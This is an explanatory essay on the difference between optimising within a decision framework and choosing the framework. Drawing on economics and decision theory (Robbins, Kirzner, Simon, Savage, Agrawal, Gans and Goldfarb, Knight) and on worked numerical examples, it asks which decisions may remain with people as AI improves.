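# Optimising within a framework and choosing the framework: which decisions remain with people as AI improves

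## Solving a given problem and choosing the problem

Optimisation is the search for the option that scores best on a stated measure. Airlines use it to draw up timetables and factories use it to plan production. Training an AI system is also optimisation, because an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the system to reduce its error on a set of examples as far as it can. In each case somebody has first settled what counts as a better result (the objective), which options to consider, what limits apply (the constraints) and how the relevant part of the world behaves (the model). Together these four things make up the *framework* of a decision problem. *Optimisation within a framework* means finding the best option once all four are fixed. *Framework choice* means deciding or changing any of them, including which problem to work on.

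Economists, statisticians and management theorists drew this distinction decades ago for their own purposes, and AI has made it a practical matter. As machines do more of the work within frameworks, what is left to people depends on who chooses the frameworks and on whether choosing a framework is a different kind of activity from solving problems within it.

### What the calculation needs before it starts

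Decision theory, the formal study of choice, has a standard way of writing a problem down. A decision-maker picks an action $x$ from a set of available actions $X$. The result depends on the state of the world, $\theta$, which the decision-maker does not know, and a function $u(x,\theta)$ gives every combination of action and state a score. With the help of some data $D$, the decision-maker attaches a probability to each state, then takes the action with the highest average score:

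$$\max_{x \in X} \; \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid D)\, u(x, \theta)$$

Computers are very good at this, and can often get close to the best answer even when $X$ is too large to search completely. But $X$, $u$, the list of states and the data all come from outside the calculation. An action missing from $X$ cannot be chosen, however good it is. Data can shift probability only among the listed states, so a state that nobody listed has probability zero both before and after the data arrive. The formula also doesn't test whether $u$ measures the right thing.

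Choosing a framework therefore involves four decisions: which ends to pursue, which options to consider and within what limits, how to model the world, and which problem to take up. The formula has no symbol for the last decision because anyone who writes the formula has already chosen the problem.

A second optimiser could supply what the first is missing, for instance by searching for actions to add to $X$. But the second search would need its own objective and space of candidates, which someone or something would have to supply. People disagree about whether this regress is a serious obstacle or an ordinary feature of all problem solving.

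### A clinic with 100 hours

Suppose a clinic has 100 hours of doctors' time and 200 people waiting. Of these, 160 are routine patients, who each take half an hour and gain 1 unit of health. The other 40 are complex patients, who each take 2 hours and gain 6 units.

If the clinic wants to see as many people as possible, it takes the routine patients first. They use 80 hours, and the remaining 20 hours cover 10 complex patients. If it wants the largest gain in health, it takes the complex patients first, because treating them yields 3 units per hour, compared with 2 for routine patients. All 40 complex patients take 80 hours, which leaves 20 hours for 40 routine patients.

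| Plan | Routine | Complex | Patients seen | Health gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 160 | 10 | 170 | 220 |
| Most health | 40 | 40 | 80 | 280 |
| Either aim, with telephone visits | 160 | 30 | 190 | 340 |

The first two rows differ only in their aim. Both plans are correct solutions, and the clinic can't choose between them by doing more arithmetic. It could merge the two aims by counting each patient seen as worth $w$ units of health on top of the medical gain. The first plan then scores $170w + 220$ and the second $80w + 280$. The first scores higher whenever $w$ is above two-thirds, but the clinic still has to decide what $w$ is.

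The third row shows the result of changing the options. Somebody notices that routine patients would do just as well with a 15-minute phone call. Calls to all 160 take 40 hours, which leaves 60 hours for 30 complex patients. This plan beats both earlier ones on both measures, which rearranging the old appointments could not have achieved. Routine calls now yield 4 units an hour and complex visits yield 3, so the same schedule is best for both aims and the argument over $w$ no longer matters.

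Choosing a framework is different from choosing values, although people often treat them as the same. Whoever thought of using the telephone changed the framework without changing the clinic's values. The solved problem did contain a hint of where to look, because under the health objective one more hour would have allowed two more routine visits, worth 2 units. An optimiser can work out the value of loosening a limit that appears in the problem, but it could not evaluate the telephone because the problem did not include it.

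The model of the world matters just as much. Suppose complex patients gain 6 units if a new treatment works and 2 if it does not. Treating them first then yields 280 units or 120, while treating routine patients first yields 220 or 180. The two plans have the same expected yield when the treatment has a 50% chance of working. The clinic could run a trial to find out whether the chance is higher or lower than that. But if the real danger is an influenza outbreak that doubles the queue, and the model doesn't include one, the calculation will still divide all the probability between the treatment working and failing.

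A manager also chooses which problem to solve. Treating everyone face to face would take 160 hours and produce 400 units. A manager who tried to fix the shortage of hours instead of reallocating them would need 60 more hours of doctors' time, or only 20 once the telephone visits were running. Another might ask why so many people in the district develop complex conditions.

### Robbins and Kirzner on given ends

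The division between ends and means is part of how economics defines itself. Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, defined the subject as the study of human behaviour "as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, notes that many still credit Robbins with the most widely used definition of economics. On this view, the economist is neutral between ends. Robbins imagined a community of pleasure-seekers whom a preacher converts to asceticism. Rents on vineyards fall and rents on quarries for church stone rise. The economist analyses the new situation with the same tools as the old one, and does not have to explain why the people changed their minds.

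Robbins also took technique as given. In his view, economists start from the available methods of making cotton goods, for example, and other people work those methods out. So both the ends and many of the options are determined outside the analysis.

This left out half of what people do when they decide, according to Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, which puts ignorance and error at the centre of its account of markets. *Entrepreneurship and the Market Approach to Development* (Kirzner, 1971) describes the ordinary economic decision as a calculation whose outcome is "already implicit in the relationship between given ends and means". Kirzner contrasted this with alertness, a readiness to notice ends worth having and means that nobody has yet used. An observer who knows all the facts of a situation can compute the best choice and still fail to predict what the person in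 it will do, because that person may not have seen those facts. Kirzner called the computed optimum potentially "profoundly irrelevant" for that reason. Making sure that somebody sees the best course of action is a separate task from finding it.

Kirzner's 1973 book *Competition and Entrepreneurship* turned this into a theory of the entrepreneur. The economist Klein summarises the theory as saying that entrepreneurship helps to formulate the ends and means that define an optimisation problem, and also lets a person leave one such problem for a better one. *Israel M. Kirzner* (Douhan, Eliasson and Henrekson, 2006) recounts a later example of his, the arrival of the motor car. In Kirzner's view, the market was already out of balance before cars arrived, because too many resources were going into horse-drawn carriages and nobody had yet acted on that fact. Even a carriage-maker with perfectly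 efficient workshops would have been solving the wrong problem.

Kirzner also denied that alertness is a kind of systematic search, as Douhan and colleagues point out. If he is right, a machine with more searching power need not be any better at discovering frameworks. But his argument is theoretical and concerns markets, where an overlooked opportunity shows up as something selling for more than it costs to produce. In his account, the prospect of profit draws people's attention to such gaps. A public clinic that has overlooked telephone visits gets no such signal.

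Salerno (2009), a critic from Kirzner's own school, argues in *Lionel Robbins* that Kirzner's contrast misreads Robbins, who took ends as given for the economist but never supposed that they were fixed for the person acting. The converted pleasure-seekers, for example, drop one set of ends and take up another. Salerno seems right, and Kirzner's later wording is consistent with this correction. In a 1979 passage reproduced in Liberty Matters' *Purposeful Human Action and Entrepreneurship*, Kirzner wrote that human action "in its totality" has an entrepreneurial element, which accounts for a person's awareness of the framework, and an economising element, which accounts for efficiency within it. So the distinction is between two parts of one decision, not two kinds of people, and it does not by itself settle which part a machine could take over.

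### Simon on routine and novel decisions

Herbert Simon, who worked on both management and early AI, placed organisational decisions on a scale in his 1960 book *The New Science of Management Decision*. At one end are programmed decisions, which are repetitive enough for an organisation to have a definite procedure for them. At the other end are nonprogrammed decisions, which are "novel, unstructured and consequential", so people must rely on general intelligence to make them. Simon also divided decision-making into three phases: intelligence (looking for situations that call for a decision), design (inventing possible courses of action) and choice (selecting among them).

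Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, applied this scheme to business computing. Their example of a fully structured problem is stock control where demand, delivery times and costs are all predictable. A rule detects the problem (stock has fallen below a set level), a formula calculates the size of the order, and the order goes out without anyone making a decision. All three phases run by procedure, whereas in the clinic only the choice phase does. Thinking of telephone visits was design, and noticing that the real trouble was a shortage of hours was intelligence in Simon's sense.

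Simon's distinction between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions does not quite match the one between optimising and choosing a framework. A nonprogrammed decision may take place inside a clear framework that nobody has met before, and a programmed one may include a routine for generating options. Simon also considered it normal for the phases of a decision to nest. Designing an option can raise a new problem with its own intelligence, design and choice phases, which is the regress of searches described above.

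For Simon, a decision is programmed to the extent that somebody has worked out a procedure for it, so the boundary moves whenever somebody works out another. Gorry and Morton preferred the words "structured" and "unstructured" because they wanted a label that depended less on the computer and more on the basic character of the problem. They held that in unstructured cases the human decision-maker must supply judgment, evaluation and insight into how to define the problem. The change matters because under Simon's definition people keep whatever nobody has yet turned into a procedure, while under Gorry and Morton's some problems are reserved for people by their character. Simon forecast that machines would come to make both programmed and nonprogrammed decisions. Simon (1973) later examined whether ill-structured problems lie beyond AI in a way that well-structured ones do not.

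Gorry and Morton also borrowed from Robert Anthony, a writer on management, a division of work that shows how firms have handled framework choice. A few senior people decide on the organisation's objectives and policies, managers see that it uses its resources well in pursuit of them, and operational staff carry out tasks whose goals and resources others have spelled out. Firms first used computers for these operational tasks.

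### Savage's small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), the statistician Leonard Savage gave a well-known justification for the expected score formula. He showed that a person whose preferences obey seven postulates will choose as if maximising an expected value. Savage openly acknowledged that the theory leaves some decisions to the person using it.

In Savage's opening example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, which may be rotten, still in its shell. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Three acts and two states give six consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelette to five good eggs ruined. Savage then considered cases where this table of acts and states leaves something out. If the cook does not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelette, the two states become four. If the cook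 would have to choose something else to eat after ruining the omelette, "break into bowl" must be split into several acts, one of which ends in toast. The theory can accommodate any such addition, but nothing in it prompts the cook to make one.

Taken to its limit, this method would have a person list every possible policy for the rest of their life, consider each against every possible history of the universe, and choose once. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous". People instead use what Savage named small worlds, simplified situations in which the method can work. A small world leaves out distinctions, so its consequences are never as definite as they look. A man choosing between a saloon car and a convertible seems to be comparing two certain outcomes, but the convertible's value to him depends on whether he gets his holiday in the sun, whether his family stays healthy and whether prices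 rise. The clinic's "1 unit of health" leaves out similar uncertainty.

Savage stated a test for a good small world. It must itself obey the postulates, and its probabilities must match those that the person would hold in the full, "grand" world: $\bar{P}(B) = P([B])$, where $B$ is an event in the small world and $[B]$ is the same event described in complete detail. A further condition covers utility. But applying the test requires the grand world, which nobody can write down. Savage could not formulate practical rules for selecting small worlds, and suspected that the selection was a matter of "judgment and experience" for which no complete general principles exist.

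Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians have forgotten this restriction and treat the theory as the rational way to make any choice. The complaint is fair, but Savage gave two reasons for the restriction. The first is that the full task is far beyond human powers; Savage thought people could not carry it out even for a picnic or a game of chess. More computing power would ease that difficulty, at least in part. It would not help with the second, which is that "the entire history of the universe" is too vague to serve as a list of states, and Savage doubted anyone could make it precise without losing its generality. The lack of explicit rules for selecting small worlds does not show that only people can select them, since Savage thought that people learn to do it by practice and mostly agree on the results.

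Engineers have sometimes avoided this difficulty by creating a restricted setting in which they could optimise. The computer scientist Ben Recht gives the example of chip design in *The Irrational Decision*, a book reviewed in Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*. Laying out a chip was too complicated until designers limited themselves to standard components, after which optimisation algorithms could find good layouts. It helped that a chip, unlike a city or a government, is a sealed object whose makers control everything in it. Recht concludes that people can mechanise a task only after they have stated the actions, outcomes and measures, and that where they cannot agree on an objective, "we can't optimize a trade-off". The clinic example supports the second point as long as $w$ is unsettled. The first point leaves open who, or what, states the actions,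 outcomes and measures.

Recht also cautions that researchers compare machines with people on tasks they can score, which means somebody has already fixed the goal and the measure. A long run of machine victories on such tasks is strong evidence that machines can optimise within a framework, but much weaker evidence that they can choose one.

### Where the positions part

Most of the disagreement about which decisions will remain with people comes from four questions, which are easy to confuse because a single decision can raise all of them.

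One question is whether machines can choose frameworks, for example whether a system that had only seen the clinic's timetable could come up with the telephone, or with a better problem than the timetable. Some writers say this is impossible in principle, often citing Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can give reliable probabilities or perhaps even list the possible outcomes. Others think choosing a framework is a larger search of a kind that machines already carry out.

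Even a machine that could do this would need to know what the clinic is for, unless it is to choose the ends too. So it matters whether people can state a goal and its limits fully enough for someone else to act on them, which is called *specification*. A director who asks for "the most health" gets a plan that turns away 120 routine patients, and may discover only on reading it that she meant to ask for something else.

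A machine's ability to choose ends well does not settle whether people *should* hand that choice over to it. Someone could accept that a machine would set $w$ more wisely than the clinic's board and still think that the board, or the patients, should set it.

Economists distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. The board may keep its right to approve every schedule while software drafts the schedules, estimates the gains and picks the three options the board sees. If the board has neither the time nor the knowledge to look for a fourth, it is not obvious how much of the decision it still controls.

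## The view that people supply judgment while machines predict

One view is that people will keep choosing frameworks because machines are good at a different task, prediction. The best-developed version comes from Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto. Their 2018 book *Prediction Machines* treats AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which they define as using information one has to fill in information one lacks. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and the things they use with it become more valuable. Goldfarb recalled in a 2026 podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, that the book named data and judgment as the things people use with prediction.

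In the notation of the expected-score formula, machines supply the probabilities $p(\theta \mid D)$ and people supply the scores $u(x,\theta)$.

### Finding out what outcomes are worth

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) model a person who has to work out the payoff of each action in each state of the world, which takes time and effort. They call this process judgment. Textbook decision theory treats these payoffs as already known. Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card transaction. If the bank knew the transaction was fraudulent, it would refuse it without further thought. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it loses by turning away an honest customer and how much by paying a thief. A better fraud detector estimates the probability of fraud more accurately but does not supply those two losses.

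Cheaper prediction can make judgment more valuable, as a small example shows. Suppose a doctor must choose between operating on a tumour and watching it, and watching is worth 10 to the patient. The tumour is one of two equally likely types, and a scan would show which. For each type, the operation is equally likely to be worth 16 or 0 to the patient, and the doctor can find out which only by talking to the patient.

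With neither scan nor conversation, operating is worth 8 on average, so the doctor watches and gets 10. The scan alone changes nothing, because operating is still worth 8 on average whichever type appears. With conversation alone, the doctor learns a quarter of the time that the operation is worth 16 for both types, and operates. Otherwise watching is still better, so the average is 11.5. With both, the doctor asks only about the type the patient has, operates half the time, and averages 13. So conversation adds 1.5 without the scan and 3 with it.

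Judgment also causes delay. If each round of talking settles the question with probability $\lambda$, and each round of delay shrinks the payoff to a fraction $\delta$ of what it was, then the share of the payoff that survives is, on average,

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{1-\delta(1-\lambda)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the share is 0.87. After a scan, the conversation is worth 0.87 × 13 = 11.3, so the doctor has it. Without a scan, the conversation is worth at most about 9.6, which is less than 10, so the doctor doesn't start it. In this example, cheaper prediction creates a demand for judgment.

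Economists call two things complements when more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes when it lowers it. In this model, prediction and judgment are complements over most of the range, but they become substitutes when judgment is almost instant. A doctor without a scan will then work through both types anyway, so faster judgment saves that doctor time on two rounds, but saves a doctor with a scan time on only one. In the example, the scan's value peaks at about 1.85 when $\hat\lambda$ is 0.92 and falls to 1.5 when judgment is instant.

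Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia, gives an example in which the payoffs are much harder to determine. Universities can train software on past records to predict which applicants will get good grades. But their real aim is something like producing graduates who do well, behave well and support the institution, and nobody knows exactly how grades relate to that aim. In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, Prat (2019) concludes that better grade prediction should push university leaders to ask deeper questions about what they want from admissions, and that analysing big data cannot answer those questions. Applicants also adapt to the university's admissions rule, so past records are no longer a good guide to the people who apply.

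Agrawal and colleagues define automation as encoding judgment in a machine's behaviour, and they sort situations by how often they occur. In common situations, people already know the best action and can program it. In the rarest, no useful prediction exists and the best anyone can do is follow a safe default, which a machine can follow too. People are left with the situations in between, which are not necessarily the hardest. In these, a machine can identify the situation, but nobody has yet worked out what to do about it. They add that once people exercise judgment in these situations, others can study and program that judgment too.

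### Hidden costs and hidden opportunities

Better prediction also changes which kind of judgment is worth having. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) distinguishes the ability to notice hidden opportunities from the ability to notice hidden costs. Suppose a safe action pays 10, while a risky one pays 14 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, and the two states are equally likely. A factor that these figures leave out may raise or lower the good payoff by 8.

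Without a prediction, the risky action pays 7 on average, so the default is the safe action, which pays 10. Someone who notices the hidden opportunity raises the risky action's average to 11 and switches to it, gaining 1. Noticing the hidden cost only confirms the safe choice. If a machine predicts that the state is good, the default becomes the risky action. Noticing the opportunity then no longer changes the decision, but someone who notices the cost learns that the risky action pays 6 and gains 4 by switching back to the safe one.

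So better prediction substitutes for one kind of judgment and complements the other. In this model, AI benefits people who can see why an attractive recommendation is a bad idea. People skilled at backing long shots lose some of their advantage, because everyone can now use the machine to see when the odds are good.

### Noticing what could be better

Most work involves a series of decisions. A designer or writer improves something, looks at it again, and either sees another improvement or stops. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model this process in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. They use *opportunity judgment* to mean the ability to see that something could be started or improved, which is close to what Kirzner called alertness. Of all the abilities in these models, it is the closest to framework choice because it adds new options and problems.

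In each round the worker spots an opportunity with probability $\gamma$. Acting on it brings a net benefit $M$, the value of the improvement minus the cost of the effort, and then the worker looks again. With probability $1-\gamma$ the worker sees nothing and the process ends. Every round starts from the same position, so the value $V$ of the whole process satisfies

$$V = \gamma(M + V), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V = \frac{\gamma M}{1-\gamma}$$

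The expected number of improvements is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. A worker with $\gamma = 0.5$ makes one on average, and a worker with $\gamma = 0.8$ makes four. If each improvement is worth 10, their processes are worth 10 and 40 on average.

Both workers now get a tool, such as design software, that raises $M$ to 15. The tool increases what any amount of effort achieves, or makes that effort less burdensome, but it also makes extra effort less worthwhile. Workers therefore put less effort into each round. They are still better off, because they would have gained even if they had kept working as hard as before. The processes are now worth 15 and 60, so the gap between the two workers has grown from 30 to 45.

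The ratio between them is still four to one, though, as it was before the tool. Opportunity judgment complements the tool because it multiplies whatever an improvement is worth, and anything else that raised $M$ by half would have had the same effect. That generality is useful to the economists, who apply one model to both computers and AI. But it also means that the only thing specific to AI in the result is the assumption that AI raises $M$ and leaves $\gamma$ unchanged.

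Under the conditions the paper considers natural, however, the tool substitutes for skill at carrying out improvements, because it helps a clumsy worker more than a deft one. The paper cites a study by Teodoridis of how Microsoft's Kinect sensor affected researchers by giving them cheap machine vision. Specialists in machine vision published less, while generalists who could see uses for the technology gained. The finding fits the model well, although the Kinect did not suggest research projects.

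### When better diagnosis is worth more

The same paper contains a second ability, *payoff judgment*, which means knowing which action is best in a given state of the world. A physician receives a diagnosis that is right with probability $p$. With probability $\alpha$ the physician can identify a treatment for the condition diagnosed; otherwise nothing happens and the payoff is zero. Suppose treating the right disease is worth 100 and treating the wrong one costs 50. The expected payoff, before counting effort, is

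$$\alpha\,[\,100p - 50(1-p)\,] = \alpha\,(150p - 50)$$

At an accuracy of 0.7 this is $55\alpha$, and at 0.9 it is $85\alpha$. If an AI tool raises accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 and the physician works as hard as before, the gain is $30\alpha$. The gain is 27 for a physician who can identify a treatment nine times in ten, but only 9 for one who can do so three times in ten, because most of that physician's improved diagnoses don't lead to a treatment. Agrawal and colleagues infer that such tools should go first to physicians with the knowledge and authority to act on the improved diagnoses.

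But a tool that improves the diagnosis at any given level of effort may also lead physicians to put in less. In the paper's physician example, where the tool adds to the physician's own contribution, the first effect is provably larger, so accuracy rises. In its general model, either effect can be larger. Suppose the tool saves effort worth 20 to each physician, and accuracy slips from 0.7 to 0.65. The gain from the tool is then $20 - 7.5\alpha$. Both physicians still want the tool, but the better one now gains less, 13.25 against 17.75, because each extra error costs that physician more. Payoff judgment complements the tool only if diagnoses are more accurate after physicians have adjusted their effort.

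Judgment also means different things in the two models. In the 2019 model, it means finding out what outcomes are worth. In the physician model, the values 100 and −50 are fixed from the start, and $\alpha$ measures whether the physician can find a treatment, which is a question about means. The 2019 model, where the worth of an outcome is initially unknown, is more useful for considering whether people will keep the choice of ends.

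### Automation, pay and control

Full automation requires somebody to state the judgment in advance, through rules, training data or settings. Agrawal and colleagues model this as a handicap, multiplying the person's opportunity judgment and payoff judgment each by a factor no greater than 1. For the worker with $\gamma = 0.8$, a factor of 0.75 gives the automated system a $\gamma$ of 0.6, so it makes 1.5 improvements on average where the worker makes four. To match the worker's original 40, the system must net about 27 per improvement. Once the worker has the tool and produces 60, the system must net 40 per improvement. Agrawal and colleagues call this a paradox, because better tools may make full automation *less* likely by raising the value of the person it would replace.

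The conclusion depends heavily on that factor. By definition, the machine's judgment can equal the person's but never exceed it. A machine with a $\gamma$ of 0.9 would make nine improvements on average, and netting 7 on each would be enough to beat the worker with the tool. The paradox also assumes that the automated system doesn't improve while the tool does, although the same advance will often improve both. The paper's historical examples are mixed too. Bessen found that employment in retail banking rose as cash machines spread, but the telephone company AT&T did eventually automate call switching, although this took nearly a hundred years by Feigenbaum and Gross's account.

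Two papers from 2026 have opposing implications for whether judgment will stay with people. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, consider jobs where the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task, so one bad task spoils the whole. If a machine takes over one of a worker's three tasks, the worker can spend half the day on each of the other two. The worker gets better at those tasks, so a machine then has to beat a higher standard to take them over. Labour income can rise as a result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study jobs as sequences of steps and find that AI tends to take over runs of adjacent steps. Because a step is more likely to go to AI when its neighbours have, the usual rule that people and machines each do what they are relatively best at can fail. A judgment that sits between two automated steps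 may therefore go to the machine even where a person would judge better. Goldfarb's own work gives a reason to expect judgment to survive as the valuable bottleneck, but only where handing it back to a person in the middle of the job is easy.

On pay, the 2025 model gives a forecast with a turning point. With some specific assumptions about effort and success, the value that a worker produces is

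$$V = \frac{\gamma_0}{1-\delta\gamma}\left(\frac{\alpha^2\Delta^2 s}{4} + \frac{\theta}{s}\right)$$

Here $s$ is skill at carrying out improvements, $\Delta$ is the size of an improvement, $\theta$ is the quality of the tool, $\gamma_0$ is the chance of spotting the first opportunity, and $\delta$ discounts later rounds. The tool enters only through $\theta/s$, so a worker with half the skill gets twice the boost, which narrows the gap between workers. The fraction in front multiplies everything, so workers who spot more opportunities get more out of the tool, which widens the gap. The paper shows that if skill varies enough compared with opportunity judgment, inequality first falls as tools improve and then rises.

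Part of that later rise occurs only because the formula allows effort to fall below zero. If two workers differ only in skill, one at 0.5 and the other at 1, the formula eventually puts the less skilled worker ahead as $\theta$ grows, and the gap then widens. With effort held at zero or above, the gap closes and stays closed. Differences in $\gamma$ still widen the gap, so the forecast depends on people continuing to differ in an ability that the tool does not supply. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, find a similar fall and rise in many of the cases they study, but through a different mechanism. In their model, the outcome depends on whether workers who are good at one task are good at the others, and on how their skills compare with the technology's.

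Most of the evidence so far concerns narrowing inequality. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems call-centre staff solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% among novices, with little effect on the best. Agrawal and his co-authors argue that experienced agents had mainly been better at predicting the right response, which the machine could now do for everyone. They have less evidence of widening inequality. Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition, and it made weaker debaters clearer and stronger ones more credible and better at refutation. Agrawal and his co-authors interpret clarity as implementation and the other skills as judgment, which is plausible, but Roldán-Monés did not label them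 that way. Their theory also predicts that inequality falls and then rises, so it can fit either finding until somebody can say where the turning point is.

The last application is to teams in which one person is good at spotting opportunities, another is good at judging results, and each message between them has a cost. Suppose ten opportunities come up and four attempts succeed. The first person must report all ten opportunities if the second runs the work, but only the four successes if the first runs it alone. Running it alone therefore saves messages, but bearing the cost of a message after each success weakens the incentive to try. If a tool raises the success rate to nine in ten, the saving almost disappears. Agrawal and colleagues expect tools to shift control first from people who are good at execution to people with judgment, and perhaps back again later. In their worked example,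 however, the best person to put in charge stays the same however good the tool becomes. They attribute this to the formula they chose, so their expectation remains a conjecture.

### If the tool also spots opportunities

Everything said so far about $\gamma$ assumes that the tool leaves it unchanged. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that a tool might raise opportunity judgment directly, and that total effort could then rise even as effort in each round fell. Elsewhere it describes generative AI as something that "provides aspects of both types of judgment". Yet in the model, a worker's use of a tool never changes $\gamma$ or $\alpha$.

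The arithmetic can easily be extended to include a machine that spots opportunities, but the result depends on how far these overlap with the ones the worker spots, which the original model leaves out. If the machine spots an opportunity in half of all rounds, independently of the person, the worker who used to miss half of the time now misses a quarter of the time, and the one who used to miss a fifth now misses a tenth. If the machine instead spots an opportunity nine times in ten, including every time either worker would have seen one, both workers now miss a tenth of the time.

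| What the tool does | Worker with γ = 0.5 | Worker with γ = 0.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool (M = 10) | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Raises M to 15 | 15 | 60 | 45 |
| Also spots half of what the worker misses | 45 | 135 | 90 |
| Also spots all that either worker would, and more | 135 | 135 | 0 |

In the third row, a person's ability to spot opportunities is worth more than in the earlier rows. In the fourth it is worth nothing, because the process produces 135 no matter who is involved. The value of this ability therefore depends on whether people see opportunities that the machine misses. If they do, they could still have a valuable role even when the machine is better at spotting opportunities overall. But a machine only slightly better than the best person could make that person's judgment redundant if it catches everything the person would.

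Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, object that most economic models still treat AI either as a replacement for labour or as a complement to human judgment, without explaining what determines the supply of that judgment. In their view, AI is driving the cost of any measurable work towards zero, including much work once considered creative and analytical, which leaves people to check the output. MIT Sloan (2026), in a press release on the same paper, warns of machine output piling up faster than anyone can verify it.

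The press release also says that firms that automate entry-level work may cut off the supply of future experts, because people learn to guide and check the work of others in junior jobs. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model cannot represent this problem, because it treats $\gamma$ as a trait that workers bring with them. Suppose workers instead develop $\gamma$ partly by doing the tasks that the tool now does, and the next generation reaches 0.7 where the last reached 0.8. With the tool they would produce 35, less than the 40 their predecessors produced without it. MIT Sloan adds that AI can also train experts faster than before, which would raise $\gamma$. Nobody in this debate has yet measured which effect is larger.

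### Whether judgment is itself a prediction problem

The 2019 chapter by Agrawal and colleagues rests on the claim that, outside simple experiments in closed settings, AI then had no way to work out a payoff function that resides in people. They state in a footnote that they assume only humans can exercise judgment. This assumption was reasonable in 2019, but it was not a proven result, and the same economists had already described how it might stop being true. When a person overrides a machine because of a hidden cost, the override becomes data. After enough overrides, the machine may infer when such costs arise, and prediction replaces judgment. They noted that this could fail because some events are too rare to learn from, because people may refuse to share information, or because workers who know they are training their replacement have good reason to sabotage the training. Only the first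 obstacle comes close to limiting what a machine could learn in principle, since the other two depend on whether people cooperate.

Goldfarb went further in an interview on Justified Posteriors with its hosts, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin. He said the 2018 book did not account for how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. Asked whether prediction would keep absorbing judgment, he agreed that with enough data a machine can learn to predict judgment, and that people then move to higher-level decisions. (He credited the idea to Prat, who argued nearly the opposite in a published comment.) But he said that there may never be enough data, that tastes change, and that nobody observes what would have happened under a different choice. Fradkin replied that people face the same problems, and Goldfarb agreed.

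As an example of the work left at the higher level, Goldfarb described a man who runs AI at a large healthcare organisation. He used to build tools. Now twenty or more people come to him each week with a product to sell, and he picks one or two, using what he knows about which decisions his colleagues will give up, who has the power to resist and who will merely be unhappy. Benzell suggested that this sounded like a good job for an AI. Goldfarb thought an AI could do it in principle but that we are a long way off. His answer is persuasive about the present, but it concerns how long the man will keep his job, whereas the 2019 model described a difference in kind between prediction and judgment.

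When pressed for a sharper boundary, Goldfarb defined judgment quite narrowly. Benzell described a system that sees people carrying umbrellas, concludes that it is raining and leaves the sprinklers off, when the umbrellas actually belong to protesters in Hong Kong. He wondered whether sensing that the context has changed might be a distinctively human skill. Goldfarb called the mistake a failure of prediction. He said judgment is deciding whether dead plants are bad enough to justify paying for a better forecast or running the sprinklers regardless. Similarly, he said that overlooking an event nobody has thought of is a prediction failure, while judgment is deciding how much to spend on guarding against such surprises. On this view, listing the possible states, which Savage left to the experience of the person deciding, becomes part of the machine's job. People decide only how much each kind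 of error matters, and Fradkin doubted that even this is left to them, since a model may already assess how much trouble a question is worth.

Goldfarb also pointed out that an organisation that buys a model lets the vendor make some of its judgments about what matters. Because AI applies the same choices everywhere at once, a few developers could end up making judgments for a great many people. He insisted that humans are still responsible in that case. But the developers are not the people whose decisions are at stake, so it can be true that people supply the judgment even if nearly everyone supplies less of it.

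His final position is that if the purpose of machines is to help people, they need to know what people want, and that information comes from people. This argument doesn't depend on what machines can't do, so it holds however capable they become, as long as their purpose is to help people. It leaves rather little to people, though. In the tumour example, only the patient can settle whether the operation is worth 16 or 0, but the argument doesn't require a doctor to be the one who asks.

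## The view that no machine can choose a framework

Goldfarb leaves room for machines to learn more and more of what people now call judgment. Other writers think there is a limit, because no machine can choose a framework. Economists of entrepreneurship base this claim on the openness of the future, the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg on how new knowledge comes about, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith on the mathematics of complex systems.

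The claim that no machine can choose a framework depends on there being a limit on computation in general. It is much easier to show that the language models of 2024 could not do something, but that would not show that later models can't do it.

### Acting without a list of outcomes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A champagne maker faces risk, because he can't tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. Someone launching a product unlike anything on sale has no past record from which to estimate the odds. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, and in its extreme form even the possible outcomes are unknown. Firms can insure against risk or budget for it, so Knight thought profit came from acting under uncertainty.

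Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein, who combine Knight's ideas with Austrian economics, use the term *entrepreneurial judgment* for deciding what to do with resources when no model or rule settles the matter. They set it against Kirzner's alertness, since noticing an opportunity does not yet commit any resources to it. The case against machines that comes out of this tradition runs as follows:

1. A calculation can pick the best action only from a list of actions and outcomes that somebody has supplied.
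2. When entrepreneurs act, nobody can supply that list, partly because entrepreneurs and their rivals will create some of the outcomes themselves.
3. So no calculation can pick the entrepreneur's best action.
4. Machines only calculate.
5. So the decision has to come from a person.

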